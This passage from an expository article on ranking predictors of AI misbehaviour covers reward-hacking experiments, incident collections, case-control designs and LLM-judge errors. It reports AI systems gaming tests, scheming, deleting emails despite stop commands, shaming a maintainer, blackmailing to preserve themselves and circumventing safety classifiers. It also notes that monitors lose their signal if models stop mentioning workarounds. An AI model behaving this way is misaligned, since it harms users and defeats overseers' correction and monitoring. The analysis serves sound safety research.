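| Task family | 16.3% | 82.5% | 0.80 |
| Agent | 20.8% | 76.1% | 0.68 |
| Amount of data | 47.9% | 70.7% | 0.60 |
| Warning in the prompt | 54.0% | 60.2% | 0.53 |

The warning clearly had an effect, but knowing which runs included it would hardly help anyone guess which involved reward hacking. The p-value is low partly because Prasad and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on the same data with and without the warning, which removed most of the variation between tasks. The judges agreed on both runs in 552 pairs. In 470 of these, the agent cheated in both runs or in neither. In 55 it cheated only without the warning, and in 27 only with it.

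These pairs also show that an odds ratio can depend on what the analyst holds constant. Within pairs, the odds of cheating were about 2.0 times as high without the warning (55/27). Comparing the overall rates of 60.2% and 54.0% gives an odds ratio of 1.29. Both figures are correct, but the first compares runs that are alike in every other recorded way, while the second compares the averages of two very mixed groups. A table of odds ratios should state which kind it contains, because the choice could move a factor several places in the ranking.

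The warning's effect also varied widely between agents. It reduced cheating by 24.4 points for GPT-5.4. Cheating by DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 8.3 points, though that could be chance. Without GPT-5.4, the average fall across the other six agents is 3.2 points, so someone using that average to forecast the effect on GPT-5.4 would have underestimated it by 21 points.

The high AUC for task family doesn't carry over to new tasks either. An analyst who had only the first two families would have expected about 77.5% cheating in the third, where the rate was 16.3%. That forecast has a log loss of 1.29, worse than the 0.69 from forecasting 50% for every run. "Task family" is a label for whatever differs between the tasks, so predicting cheating on a new task requires measurable features instead, such as how easy the shortcut is to find.

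Part of the difference between families also comes from the definition of reward hacking. In the coin-flip tasks, agents often used the test labels to choose between models, against instructions. The judges were told to count this only if the final solution contained the exploit. If every forbidden use of test labels counted, this family might have one of the highest rates. The judges also agreed least on these tasks, with one finding cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

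Prasad and colleagues also report that agents that marked more experiments as worth keeping in a log of their work were more likely to be cheating. In comparisons between runs with the same agent, task family, amount of data and prompt, this count had an AUC of 0.76, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.84. The count might be useful to a monitor, but it is complete only at the end of a run. The judges could also see the log, and nobody has tested the count on held-out tasks.

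### Does a model that cheats in one way cheat in others?

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built opportunities to cheat into text games such as Wordle so that they could detect cheating without LLM judges. An agent can look through a set of files, some of which contain the hidden solution or reveal a bug in the game. Code records a hack whenever the agent reads the solution or exploits the bug. The label reliably shows what the agent did, though the agent may have opened a file without intending to cheat.

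When three games were made harder in steps, most of the five models hacked more often. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under this pressure. Forbidding hacks reduced them in every model but didn't eliminate them. The weak effect of pressure agrees with the results of Ruan and colleagues. Difficulty is measurable, so it could replace "task family" in a regression. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only ten runs for each combination of model, game and difficulty.

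Past hacking strongly predicted later hacking. When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. An analyst should therefore hold out whole sequences of games.

Roth and colleagues then compared 12 models on four kinds of hack and concluded that a model's tendency to hack in one setting doesn't predict what it does in another. GLM-5.1, for instance, read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of trials but read the hidden solution in only 10%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the rates of these two hacks is about 0.18. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, so a moderately strong relationship is possible.

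Most models were tested for exploiting bugs only about 25 times. Random error alone would give their rates a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation is 10.5, so there may be hardly any real difference between the models to predict. The results are a good reason not to rank models by a single test, but they are too noisy to show that a model's record is useless.

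### Which findings held up on new cases?

| Finding | Test on new cases |
|---|---|
| Strategic factors account for about half of the predictable variation | None |
| Goal conflict has one of the largest effects | No held-out score; much weaker in capable models without four environments |
| A long-term goal greatly increases scheming | None |
| A warning reduces reward hacking by 6 points | None; the effect varied widely between agents |
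| Logging experiments prevents cheating | Failed on new tasks |
| Harder games lead to more hacking | None beyond the three games |
| Training on insecure code causes broad misalignment | Held for GPT-4o on new prompts; consistent in only two of 12 open models |
| Larger models are more susceptible | Held for medical training data |

In a pilot by Prasad and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in two of three runs on an earlier task, and in none of three when the prompt told it to log its experiments. All the agents in the main study had to keep a log, yet more than half of their runs involved cheating. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the cheating rate barely changed when agents also had to assess each experiment's validity (56.3%, compared with 55.6% without this step).

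Järviniemi and colleagues published their code and transcripts, so other researchers could test their ranking on held-out models and environments without running new experiments.

1. **Form the groups.** The 11 environments are variations on six basic scenarios, so all the versions of a scenario should be held out together. The 23 models can be held out one at a time, and then by developer, of which there are four.
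2. **Set the baseline.** A regression has no intercept for a model it hasn't seen. The analyst could use a tenth of the held-out model's runs to estimate its usual rate in each environment, and keep the rest for scoring. The same method works for a held-out scenario.
3. **Fit and remove.** Apply the removal method to each of the 12 factors, using the training groups.
4. **Score.** Calculate the change in log loss on the held-out runs, counting each model equally. The AUC within each combination of model and environment is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on the intercept. It can't be calculated for 74 of the 253 combinations, which had no unsanctioned behaviour.
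5. **Report every gain.** Each factor will have up to 23 gains from held-out models and up to six from held-out scenarios. Some will be missing, because two of the scenarios have no goal conflict, for example.

In the published results, more irrelevant content went with more unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, less in Meta's, and almost no change in Google's. A weight estimated from the other developers' models would therefore probably make the forecasts for Meta's worse. Goal conflict should improve forecasts much less for the newest Claude models, except in the GPU scenario. With only six scenarios, the intervals would be wide, but a factor that improved the forecasts in all six would deserve a higher rank than one whose larger average gain came mostly from a single scenario.

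## What can records of real AI use show?

Records of real use avoid the artificial settings of experiments, but researchers don't assign the factors, and many collections leave out the harmless sessions needed for comparison. A random sample of ordinary conversations can support a ranking of factors if the labels for harm are accurate. Researchers who start with a collection of incidents need to add comparable harmless sessions before they can rank the factors.

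### A sample of ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", a conversation's potential to lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that intelligence agencies are stalking them.

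They also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to go with this outcome: the user's vulnerability (such as a mental health crisis), emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it in daily life, and "authority projection", in which the user treats the AI as a superior. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each factor and outcome in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

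Severe potential to distort beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Disempowerment potential mostly became more common as each factor became more severe. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs also became more common as each factor became more severe, and the associations were strongest for authority projection and attachment.

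These comparisons are possible only because the sample includes harmless conversations, but Sharma and colleagues compared rates for one factor at a time and report no test of the factors on held-out conversations. A useful test would hold out whole topics and include the topic in the baseline model. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Vulnerable users probably talk more about relationships than about code, so vulnerability might add less to a forecast that already uses the topic.

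A rare factor can again be a weak predictor despite a strong association. The analysis of authority projection covered 539 conversations, compared with 31,222 for vulnerability. At least 13,172 conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If 539 is the full count for moderate or severe authority projection, the factor was present in at most about 4% of those conversations. Its AUC as a yes/no predictor then couldn't exceed about 0.52, however high its odds ratio.

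The associations may also be overstated, because Opus 4.5 rated the factors and the outcome from the same complete transcripts, so information about the outcome could leak into the factor ratings. The first screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe factor or outcome. If it missed conversations with only one of these more often than conversations with two, they would seem to occur together more often than they do.

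To study trends, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the highest-risk topics. But people who leave ratings aren't a random sample of users, and their reasons for leaving them can change. Suppose 10 of every 100 rated conversations are troubling, and users rated the other 90 because the model failed at a task. If a better model halves those failures, the troubling share rises from 10% to 18%, even though the number of troubling conversations stays the same. Sharma and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for the trend.

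### Collections of incidents

Severe harm is so rare that a small random sample contains hardly any. Users showed signs of having taken actions they regretted in 0.018% of the Claude conversations, or about two in every 10,000. Incident collections avoid this problem by starting from the harmful cases.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. They defined scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but also counted "scheming-related" behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. Their search found 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One language model kept 183,420 that might be relevant, and another scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. 895 posts scored at least 5, and after merging duplicates the team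 had 698 separate incidents.

In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while ignoring its user's commands to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer of a software library after he rejected its code.

The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in posting about the subject doesn't explain the whole rise. Greater use of AI agents might explain it, since several new agent products came out during those months. If the number of sessions also grew 4.9-fold, the risk per session may not have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a count of the sessions in which a model could have schemed but didn't.

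Later counts don't show a steady rise. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, reportedly counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure. These numbers come from the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, a summary marked as AI-generated. If they are right, the June count was little more than 150, far below the 319 in the last month of the earlier study. Either reported incidents fell during the spring and rose again, or the Observatory counted them differently.

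### Why incidents alone cannot rank factors

An incident collection shows how common a factor is among harmful cases. Calculating the factor's odds ratio or AUC also requires knowing how common it is among harmless cases. For example, if 60% of the incidents in a collection involve coding agents, we would still need the share of harmless cases that involve them.

| Share of harmless sessions that involve coding agents | Odds ratio | AUC |
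|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The same collection is therefore consistent with coding agents being much riskier than other agents, equally risky or safer. The posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues rejected don't show how often each kind of agent works without incident, because they are mostly other complaints and discussions about AI, and people seldom post a transcript in which nothing went wrong.

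Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) respected this limit in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. They reported only counts and fitted no statistical models. They found that harm occurred most often alongside misuse, weak governance and problems in how organisations deployed the system, rather than defects in the model. Weak governance may be just as common among AI products that have harmed no children, so the counts could mislead a regulator who read them as a ranking of risk factors.

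### How the way cases are collected can create a predictor

A collection may include cases without harm and still lack a proper comparison group. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, and someone was harmed in 38% of them. The rest are mostly security weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, not ordinary sessions that ended well.

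The table covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. A "field event" is a real attack or an accident without an attacker, not a disclosure or a demonstration by researchers.

| Agent's level of autonomy | Records | Records with actual harm | Records that are field events | Field events with actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 |
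| Needs approval for actions | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 |

Autonomy predicts harm less well among field events alone (AUC 0.58) than across all records (AUC 0.71, calculated from these counts). The share of records with harm closely follows the share that are field events, because field events usually involve harm and demonstrations almost never do. Whether a record is a field event predicts harm with an AUC of 0.95.

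Autonomy may still cause harm. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, they will also produce more field events, and the pattern in the table would reflect a real risk. The pattern could equally arise because security researchers prefer to test assistants. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the harm share reflects how the cases came to light, and they warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates. The harm share also varies by source. It is 24% across the 336 records, but 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

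Safeguards are even harder to rank, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't establish whether a safeguard worked, and people seldom report safeguards that work.

Reporting bias can make a feature look like a predictor of harm even when the comparison group is perfect. Suppose people run a million coding sessions and a million other agent sessions, and 0.1% of each are harmful, which is 1,000 sessions of each kind. Programmers post 5% of their harmful sessions on X, and other users post 1%. A collection of incidents posted on X would then contain 50 from coding and 10 from other uses.

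A researcher compares these 60 incidents with a random sample of harmless sessions, half of which involve coding. The odds ratio is 5, the AUC is 0.67 and the p-value is below 0.000001, although coding has no association with harm. Cross-validation won't reveal the mistake, because the held-out incidents reached the collection in the same way. In general,

$$\text{observed odds ratio} = \text{true odds ratio} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

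where $r_1$ is the share of harmful sessions with the factor that someone reports, and $r_0$ is the share without the factor that someone reports.

The bias can also hide a real factor. If leaving an agent unattended doubles the odds of harm but halves the chance that anyone notices and reports it, the observed odds ratio will be 1. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their collection to over-represent coding agents, because X has many technology professionals, and to miss incidents at companies whose staff can't share transcripts. Under the formula, differences in reporting alone could easily produce an observed odds ratio of 1.5, but they would have to be twentyfold to produce a ratio of 20.

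### Adding harmless sessions

A case-control study supplies the missing comparison. Epidemiologists use this design for rare diseases. They start with people who have the disease, choose comparable people who don't, and compare the two groups' earlier circumstances. For AI agents, the steps could be:

1. Choose a complete log, such as one company's agent sessions over three months, and collect the confirmed harmful sessions.
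2. Draw a random sample of harmless sessions from the same log, ignoring the factors under study.
3. Record the factors in the same way for both groups, with the earlier precautions against leakage.
4. Estimate each factor's odds ratio and its AUC on held-out sessions.
5. Take the base rate from another source to convert the results into risks.

Suppose a log has a million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. Agents held production credentials in 40% of the harmful sessions and 20% of the harmless ones, as in the first invented table. The researcher keeps all the harmful sessions and 4,000 of the harmless ones.

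| | Full log | Case-control sample |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions with credentials | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Harmless sessions with credentials | 199,800 of 999,000 | 800 of 4,000 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Risk with credentials | 0.20% | 33% |
| Risk without credentials | 0.075% | 16% |

The odds ratio is the same because the researcher kept about one harmless session in 250 whether or not it had credentials. Both groups' odds of harm are therefore 250 times too high, and the error cancels in the ratio. The AUC is also the same, since it doesn't depend on the base rate.

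The risks estimated from the sample are too high, but they are easy to correct. In a logistic regression, the researcher subtracts the natural logarithm of 250, or 5.52, from the intercept. This lowers the intercept from −1.67 to −7.19, which corresponds to the true risk of 0.075% for sessions without credentials. To calculate log loss for the full log, the researcher counts each sampled harmless session 250 times.

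Someone has to record the factors for 5,000 sessions instead of a million, yet the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is only 17% larger than with the full log. With ten harmless sessions for each harmful one, it would be 7% larger.

To correct the intercept, the researcher needs a base rate from a random sample like Sharma and colleagues', a company's full logs, or a simulated deployment like OpenAI's. An error in the base rate makes every predicted risk wrong but doesn't change how the factors rank by odds ratio or AUC.

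Comparable harmless sessions are hard to find. The incidents on X come from many products and from users who chose to post. If a researcher compared them with the GitHub sessions of Richards and colleagues, the two groups would differ in products and users as well as in harm. The researcher could instead ask each person who posted an incident for their previous session with the same agent. This would supply the denominator and remove differences between users, but the reporting bias would remain because people would still post some kinds of harm more often than others.

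Matching also limits which predictors the study can rank. If each harmful session is paired with a harmless session that used the same model, both groups contain the same mix of models, so the study can't estimate how much the model matters.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A company with complete logs doesn't depend on users to report harm, but it usually has to find the harmful sessions with an LLM judge. Suppose a log of 100,000 sessions contains 100 harmful ones, and the judge flags 90% of harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). It would flag 90 harmful sessions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of the 1,089 flagged sessions, or 8%, would be harmful.

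A ranking based on these labels mostly finds predictors of the judge's mistakes. Suppose that 10% of sessions contain security words, such as "exploit" or "attack", and that these words are equally common in harmful and harmless sessions. The judge sometimes mistakes a legitimate security test for an attack, so 500 of its 999 false alarms contain these words. Its errors are unrelated to production credentials.

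| | Production credentials | Security vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful sessions with the factor | 40% | 10% |
| Truly harmless sessions with the factor | 20% | 10% |
| True odds ratio | 2.67 | 1.0 |
| True AUC | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Odds ratio with the judge's labels | 1.11 | 8.3 |
| AUC with the judge's labels | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The useless factor now ranks far above the useful one. The p-value for credentials is about 0.0000006 with the true labels and 0.17 with the judge's labels. Testing on held-out sessions doesn't help, because their labels come from the same judge.

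The published checks on real judges are too small or too lenient to rule this out. In the Claude study, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". If the judge wrongly rated just 0.05% of conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs, about two-thirds of the 0.076% with that rating would be errors. Sharma and colleagues also found a clear mistake in the flags for authority projection, where the second most common pattern was the user acting as the AI's master, the reverse of what they wanted. They caution against treating their rates as precise.

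Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked their judge on 52 posts, where it agreed with the humans' consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. They chose it from nine models using those same posts, so its score is probably a little too high. A larger problem is that 52 posts are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. Even if the judge correctly rejected 52 irrelevant posts out of 52, its false-alarm rate could still be over 5%. If it wrongly accepted just one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 460 false reports, about half of the 895 reports.

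### Auditing and correcting the labels

When harm is rare, having people check a random subsample of sessions will find few harmful ones. A random 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions would contain about one, while checking all 1,089 flagged sessions would find 90. The researcher could then run a case-control study comparing these 90 with 900 harmless sessions drawn at random from the whole log.

This fixes the ranking in the example. Credentials were present in 36 of the 90 confirmed harmful sessions and would be present in about 180 of the 900 harmless ones, so their odds ratio is 2.67 again, and their $z$ would be about 4.4. The vocabulary's odds ratio returns to 1. The whole audit takes about 2,000 human checks.

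The ten harmful sessions that the judge missed could still distort the result. If all ten had credentials, the confirmed cases would include only 30 with credentials and the odds ratio would be 2.0. The researcher should also check some unflagged sessions. A random sample of 2,000 would contain no harmful session about 82% of the time, so it is better to sample more heavily from sessions that the judge nearly flagged, and to weight each checked session to account for its chance of selection.

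A simpler correction works for the base rate if the judge's error rates are known:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Here the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or exactly 0.1%. But if the false-alarm rate were estimated at 1.1% instead of 1%, the formula would return a negative share of harmful sessions. When harm is rare, the formula requires more precise knowledge of the judge's error rates than most audits can provide.

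Correcting a regression is harder. Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020), in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*, simulated what happens when researchers treat a machine's predictions as real outcomes. Using predictions lowered the estimated coefficient from 3.87 to 3.70 and cut its standard error from 0.14 to 0.068, which made the estimate look about twice as precise as it should have. They propose using a hand-labelled set to learn how true outcomes relate to predicted ones, then simulating true outcomes from that relationship many times and refitting the regression each time.

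A correction for the judge's errors has to let the judge's accuracy vary with the factor being studied. For security vocabulary, the flags are correct in 2% of flagged sessions that contain it and 14% of those that don't. If the researcher knows only how often flags are correct overall, and so gives every flagged session the same 8% chance of being harmful and every unflagged session the same tiny chance, the vocabulary's odds ratio falls only from 8.3 to 6.8.

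A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does allow for this. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* that it calculates the result from the machine's labels, then uses a random hand-labelled subset to estimate and subtract the error. Suppose people check 5,000 random sessions. On average, they will find five harmful sessions, while the judge will have flagged about 54 of the same 5,000. The judge's rate is therefore about 0.99 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 1.09% gives 0.10%. In a regression, the correction uses the factors as well as the labels, so it can remove errors linked to a particular factor.

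The result is valid even with a bad judge, but it isn't always more precise. Song and colleagues show that, when only a small share of cases have hand labels, the basic method beats hand labels alone only if

$$\text{Var}(\hat Y) < 2\,\text{Cov}(Y, \hat Y)$$

where $Y$ is the true label and $\hat Y$ is the judge's. In the example, the left side is about six times the right side, because most flags are false. The table compares ways of using 5,000 human checks to estimate the harm rate of 0.10% in this log. The margins are rough because so few of the checked sessions are harmful.

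| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Check random sessions and ignore the judge | ±0.09 |
| Check random sessions and use basic prediction-powered inference | ±0.27 |
| The same, with the best weight on the judge's labels | ±0.08 |
| Check all 1,089 flagged sessions and 3,911 random unflagged ones | ±0.03 |

The third row shows PPI++, a refinement that relies less on the judge's labels when they are uninformative. It prevents the loss of precision but adds almost none here. The judge is much more useful for choosing which sessions people should check than for replacing people's labels.

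Song and colleagues warn against "double-dipping", using the same hand-labelled cases both to train the machine and to correct it. A researcher who improves a judge's prompt on 500 hand-labelled sessions should therefore estimate the judge's errors on other sessions. They also found that every method they tested gave biased estimates when a case's outcome affected its chance of having a true label. Incident posts are likely to have this problem, because users choose what to share partly by how badly the AI behaved. Hand-labelling every post on X would correct the judge's mistakes about those posts, but researchers still wouldn't know about the harmful sessions that nobody shared.

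## Is the best predictor the right thing to change?

The best predictor is often not the right thing to change. Accurate labels and a proper comparison group make a ranking of predictors trustworthy, but p-values and AUCs both describe sessions as they happened. A developer deciding whether to change a factor needs to know how those sessions would have gone if the factor had been different. A factor can rank first by both measures because it accompanies the real cause of harm or is an early sign of it, and in either case changing the factor may not prevent the harm.

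### Confounders, mediators, colliders and proxies

A confounder affects both the factor and the harm, so the two can be correlated even if the factor has no effect. In the first invented table, 40 of the 220 sessions with production credentials were harmful, compared with 60 of the other 780. Suppose the live system was already broken in 145 of the 220 sessions and 105 of the 780, because users hand out credentials when it is broken. If harm occurs in 25% of sessions with a broken system and 5% of the rest, regardless of the agent's permissions, the expected numbers of harmful sessions are still 40 and 60. The odds ratio is still 2.67 and the p-value is still tiny, but withdrawing the credentials would prevent no harm.

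A mediator lies on the causal path from the factor to the harm. For example, a vague instruction might lead an agent to open files outside its task, and one of those files might contain a password that the agent then misuses. Opening the files is the mediator. An analyst who compares only sessions in which agents opened the same files leaves this part of the instruction's effect out of the estimate.

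*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of a collider for two variables as anything "causally influenced by both of them". Suppose a company reviews every session that contains security vocabulary and every session in which harm occurred, so that review is a collider for vocabulary and harm. Of 10,000 sessions, 1,000 contain the vocabulary, and 1% of sessions are harmful with or without it. The reviewers therefore see 1,000 sessions with the vocabulary, 10 of them harmful, and 90 without it, all harmful. An analyst who studied only these sessions would wrongly conclude that security vocabulary prevents harm. Adding a "reviewed" column to a regression on the full log would create the same false association.

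A proxy carries information about a cause but has no effect of its own. The numbered-step format in an earlier example was a proxy for which model was running, so rewriting the prompts as plain paragraphs wouldn't have made either model safer.

### Why one regression can't give every factor's effect

Medical papers often list the adjusted odds ratios from a single regression in their second table. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading every row as the same kind of effect.

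Their example is a regression of stroke on HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. The coefficient for HIV then measures its total effect, because smoking and age are its confounders and the regression holds them constant. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient for age leaves out the effects that pass through smoking or HIV. A researcher has to drop HIV from the regression to estimate the total effect of smoking, and drop both HIV and smoking to estimate the total effect of age. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that the problem is general, because a single regression applies the same adjustments to every variable in it.

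Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient, which the regression was built to estimate, is still correct because holding smoking constant blocks the unmeasured cause's only connection with HIV. The smoking coefficient is now confounded, and the age coefficient is also biased because smoking is a collider for age and the unmeasured cause.

Regressions on agent sessions have the same problem. Jiang and Colditz's regression included the language model, the task and the stage of the session alongside curiosity. If those are the only confounders, the odds ratio for curiosity estimates its total effect. But the odds ratio for a language model would leave out any probing that the model causes by being more curious. Comparing the two odds ratios would not show whether a developer should switch models or discourage curiosity. The problem disappears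 when experimenters assign every factor at random and independently, as in the UK experiment, because no factor then influences another.

### A log with impossible tasks

In an invented log of 10,000 sessions, 2,000 have tasks that can't be done honestly, such as passing a test that contradicts the instructions. Harm occurs in 10% of those sessions and 1% of the rest, which makes 280 harmful sessions. The log also includes the agent's written reasoning, in which the agent may mention a workaround before the harmful act or at any point in a harmless session.

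| | Workaround mentioned | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions with the factor | 252 of 280 (90%) | 200 of 280 (71%) |
| Harmless sessions with the factor | 1,944 of 9,720 (20%) | 1,800 of 9,720 (19%) |
| Odds ratio | 36 | 11 |
| z | 28 | 22 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Harmful sessions after changing the factor | possibly still 280 | 100 |

Mentioning a workaround ranks first by both significance and AUC. But training the model not to mention workarounds might leave all 280 harmful sessions, because an agent can use a workaround without writing about it first. If the developer instead repairs the broken tasks, and they become as safe as the rest, the number of harmful sessions falls to 100, or 1% of 10,000.

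Putting both factors in one regression can hide the effect of the useful one. The next table shows one way the same totals could arise.

| | Workaround mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions, impossible tasks | 199 of 1,735 (11.5%) | 1 of 265 (0.4%) |
| Harmful sessions, other tasks | 53 of 461 (11.5%) | 27 of 7,539 (0.4%) |

Once the analyst knows whether the agent mentioned a workaround, knowing the type of task doesn't help predict harm. The regression would give impossible tasks an odds ratio of about 1 and a predictive gain of about zero, even though repairing them would prevent 180 of the 280 harmful sessions. This is because impossible tasks cause harm here by leading the agent to plan a workaround, and the mention already records that plan.

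The counts would be the same if writing the sentence caused the agent to act. Suppressing the sentence would then lower the risk to 0.36% in every session, leaving about 36 harmful sessions. The log alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an experimenter could find out by changing the reasoning and watching what the agent does.

### Experiments on written reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much individual sentences in a model's reasoning affect what it goes on to do. They used a scenario in which an AI model can blackmail someone over an affair, apparently to preserve itself. For each of four models, they collected 20 passages of reasoning that led to blackmail. They cut each passage just before a given sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then compared how the continuations ended with and without the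 idea in that sentence.

Models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so the team kept resampling until it no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the outcome. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model with a 50% chance of blackmail, that would change the chance by roughly two to four percentage points.

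These statements therefore look more like proxies than causes. But the experiment changed only the sentences, so a tendency towards self-preservation could still have contributed to the harmful behaviour without the model stating it.

Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, but this finding is less secure because Macar and colleagues measured it using only continuations in which the plan never reappeared. A continuation that never mentions a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the plan. With a simpler measure that didn't select continuations this way, all types of sentence had about the same importance.

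They also found that the effect of an edit depends on where the inserted sentence comes from. Handwritten sentences, or sentences copied from other passages, barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A developer who pasted a discouraging sentence into an agent's reasoning and saw little change could therefore conclude too quickly that the reasoning has no influence.

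### When a proxy is enough

A team that only wants to find harmful sessions can use the mention without knowing why it predicts harm. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the general point with two decisions about rain. During a drought, paying for a rain dance makes sense only if rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely it is to rain.

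They write the payoff from a decision $X_0$ as $\pi$, which also depends on an outcome $Y$. The effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The last factor, $\partial Y/\partial X_0$, is the decision's effect on the outcome. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so this factor is zero. Only the first part remains, and a forecast of $Y$ is enough to calculate it. A rain dance affects the payoff only through rain, so only the second part remains, and calculating it requires a causal estimate.

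Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement, which is worthwhile only for patients who live long enough to benefit. They fitted a lasso regression with 3,305 variables to data on 65,395 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, and tested it on 32,695 others. They looked at deaths between one and 12 months after surgery, leaving out the first month because the surgery itself may have caused some of those deaths. Among the riskiest 1% of patients, the share who died in that period was 56% according to the paper's text and 43.5% according to one of its tables. The team estimated that giving the riskiest tenth of the operations to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived.

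Prediction can have large benefits. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on prediction tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In all four areas, the tools produced benefits at no net cost to the government. Even so, they recommended more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion.

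This defence of prediction holds only if the decision does not change the outcome being forecast and the decision-maker knows the payoffs. Reviewing transcripts after the sessions have ended meets the first condition. In the invented log, 115 of every 1,000 sessions with the mention are harmful, compared with 100 for sessions with impossible tasks and 28 for sessions chosen at random, so the mention is the better signal for reviewers.

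Halting an agent when it mentions a workaround doesn't meet the first condition, because the halt is meant to change the outcome. The team would need to know how much harm halting prevents and how much honest work it interrupts. It would also never learn how the halted sessions would have ended, so it couldn't use them to check its forecasts. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues raise this issue in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of judges' decisions about defendants, and call for unbiased estimates of what would have happened under a different decision. The team could get such estimates by letting a random share of flagged sessions continue in a sandbox, where they can't do damage.

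The second condition is harder to meet when harm is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Internal monitoring found them in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the rate were 0.01% and the mention were as common as in the invented log, only about one flagged completion in 2,200 would contain such an attempt. Whether anyone should read the other 2,199 depends on how much harm a missed attempt would do, which few companies can quantify.

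A proxy can also stop working when people act on it. If the developer trains the model not to mention workarounds, the monitor loses its best signal, and the harm may continue.

### Can predictive accuracy identify causes?

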